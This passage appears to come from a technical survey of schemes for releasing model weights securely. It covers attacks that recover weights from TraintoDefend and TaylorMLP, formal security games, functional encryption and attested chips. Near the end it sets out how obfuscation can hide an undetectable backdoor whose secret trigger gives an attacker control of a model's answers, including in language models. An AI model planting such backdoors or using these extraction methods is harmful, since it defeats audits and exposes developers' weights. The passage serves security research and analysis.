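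Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the attacks had failed for a different reason. Similar units can switch at different inputs. If one switches at $x=1.00$ and another at $x=1.01$, an attacker who takes steps of 0.001 sees two separate jumps. The old attack measured individual units successfully but grouped the measurements badly. It treated two measurements as coming from the same unit if enough of their weights agreed, so it could merge a unit with weights $(1,2,3,4)$ and one with weights $(1,2,3,9)$.

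Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the measured weights and the bias together. This raised the share of first-layer units recovered from 0% to 100% on six small protected networks, with a relative error of at most $2^{-22.27}$. They tested recovery of only the protected first layer. But TraintoDefend's protection had depended on a flaw in the attacker's software that 48 hours of failed attacks hadn't revealed.

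### Formal definitions for releasing weights

Some developers have tried to publish weights in a form that people can run but can't easily modify or use to recover the original weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues formally define such schemes in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025). A scheme has five procedures, which train a model, run it, generate any keys, convert the original weights $W$ into a released version $W'$, and run the released version. It is correct if both versions give nearly the same outputs.

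They define security through three games:

| Game | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | $W'$ and any public key | Producing weights close to $W$ |
| Efficient inference | The same, and an input | Getting the right output for less than the cost of running $W'$ |
| Weight indistinguishability | The same, and two candidate originals trained on the same data | Identifying which original produced $W'$ |

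Yang and colleagues describe security against weight recovery as too weak to be useful in practice. For example, an attacker who finds a rescaled version of $W$ might not count as having recovered the weights, even though the rescaled model behaves identically. Still, failing to prevent weight recovery proves that a scheme is insecure.

The indistinguishability game has the opposite problem. The attacker can run $W'$ on an input for which the two originals give clearly different answers and see which answer it matches. Every correct scheme therefore fails unless the originals behave almost identically or the attacker lacks the compute to run $W'$ even once. Requiring the originals to compute the same function would fix this and turn the game into a version of iO.

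None of the games covers fine-tuning. A game for training resistance should give the attacker $W'$, a dataset and a budget, and the attacker should win by producing a model that reaches a target on some task. The attacker could do this without recovering any of the original weights.

#### TaylorMLP

TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, publishes each feed-forward part of a transformer as the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near one point. This makes the model up to eight times slower to run, and its designers claimed that fine-tuning the released version was infeasible. For a weight $w$ and a unit with bias $b$, the published coefficients are

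$$\Theta_n=\frac{w\,\sigma^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!},$$

where $\sigma^{(n)}$ is the $n$th derivative of the activation function and $z_0$ is a published number. The scheme hides $w$ and $b$.

Yang and colleagues noticed that dividing one coefficient by another cancels $w$. To see how this works, take the activation $\sigma(u)=u^3$, with $w=5$ and $u=z_0+b=2$. The first two coefficients after the constant term are

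$$\Theta_1=3wu^2=60,\qquad \Theta_2=3wu=30.$$

Their ratio gives $u=2$, so $w=30/(3\times2)=5$, and subtracting $z_0$ from $u$ gives $b$. Real activation functions need a numerical solver, but the method is the same.

On six models with up to 13 billion weights, the attack on TaylorMLP recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1%. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost at most $0.22. TaylorMLP has no secret key, so an attacker who knows the method can solve a set of equations for the weights.

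Yang and colleagues conclude that TaylorMLP fails the efficient-inference game too. Their proof assumes that recovering the weights takes much less computation than running the released model once, which may not hold when the model's answer is short. But the attacker only has to recover the weights once and can then run or fine-tune them at full speed.

### Trusting a key holder or a chip

A developer could avoid some of these limits by trusting someone or something outside the released file. In functional encryption, someone who has an encryption of $W$ and the key for a function $F$ learns $F(W)$ and nothing else about $W$. The developer could publish encrypted weights and, for each prompt a user submits, issue a key for the function that runs the weights on that prompt.

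The user and the developer must both trust whoever holds the master key. A careless or dishonest key holder could issue a key for a function that outputs the weights. Every new prompt needs a new key, so the key holder must also stay available, which makes the arrangement much like an ordinary online service. In return, the key holder could issue keys for approved kinds of fine-tuning and refuse the rest.

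Researchers can turn functional encryption into iO by letting the released program produce the encryptions it needs, which removes the need for a key holder. Suegami and colleagues made this step much faster, but in their estimates, decryption in the functional encryption scheme takes almost all the remaining time, so using that scheme alone wouldn't make a language model practical.

Trusted hardware is far closer to practical use. In *HOP*, Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used it to obfuscate general programs in the strong, simulation-based sense. Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the attacker never sees code that they could give to another program as input.

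A model developer would publish encrypted weights that only certain chips can decrypt. Before sending a chip the decryption key, the developer would ask for an attestation, a signed statement of which software the chip is running. The approved software might answer prompts but block training, or allow training only on data that passes a check.

| Approach | What the developer has to trust | What a failure exposes |
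|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | A hardness assumption and the security proof | Every released copy |
| Functional encryption | The same, and the holder of the master key | The weights, if the holder issues the wrong key |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker, the chip's physical defences and the approved software | The weights, if anyone breaks into a single chip |

Millions of attested chips may hold the same model, and an attacker can choose the weakest chip. Someone who extracts the unencrypted weights can post them, and withdrawing that chip's permission won't undo the release. Attestation could still stop the many people who have a graphics card and some training data but can't break into a chip. It also excludes honest users who don't own approved hardware.

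### What honest users would lose

An obfuscated model would resist all fine-tuning, whether the goal was to remove a safeguard or teach it a new language. Researchers couldn't study its internal representations, and nobody could repair a fault by editing the weights. Users could still run it privately on their own machines, but the developer couldn't monitor that use or withdraw the model. Releasing it would therefore carry the main risk of an open release with few of the benefits.

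Obfuscation would also make it easier to hide a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues consider an honest company that always obfuscates its models before release, and a dishonest one that plants a backdoor before obfuscating. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient auditor can tell their models apart, even with all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown this only for a narrow class of models.

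A standard argument shows why iO hides the backdoor so well. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed, and compare three models, padded to the same size and then obfuscated:

1. The first is the honest model.
2. The second also checks whether $G$ applied to certain input bits equals a random string $r$, and if so gives whatever answer the input asks for. Hardly any random strings are outputs of $G$, so the check almost certainly never succeeds. The first two models then compute the same function, and iO makes them indistinguishable.
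3. The third replaces $r$ with $G(s)$ for a secret seed $s$. No efficient auditor can tell $G(s)$ from a random string.

An auditor therefore can't distinguish the honest model from the third one, although anyone who knows $s$ can control the third model's answers. Kalavasis and colleagues add digital signatures so that people who see some altered inputs can't make new ones. They also extend the attack to language models, assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

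The developer could let an auditor inspect the original weights before release. If the auditor also received the random numbers used in the obfuscation, they could repeat it and check that the result matched the public file exactly. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor to have looked for backdoors and to keep the original weights secret.
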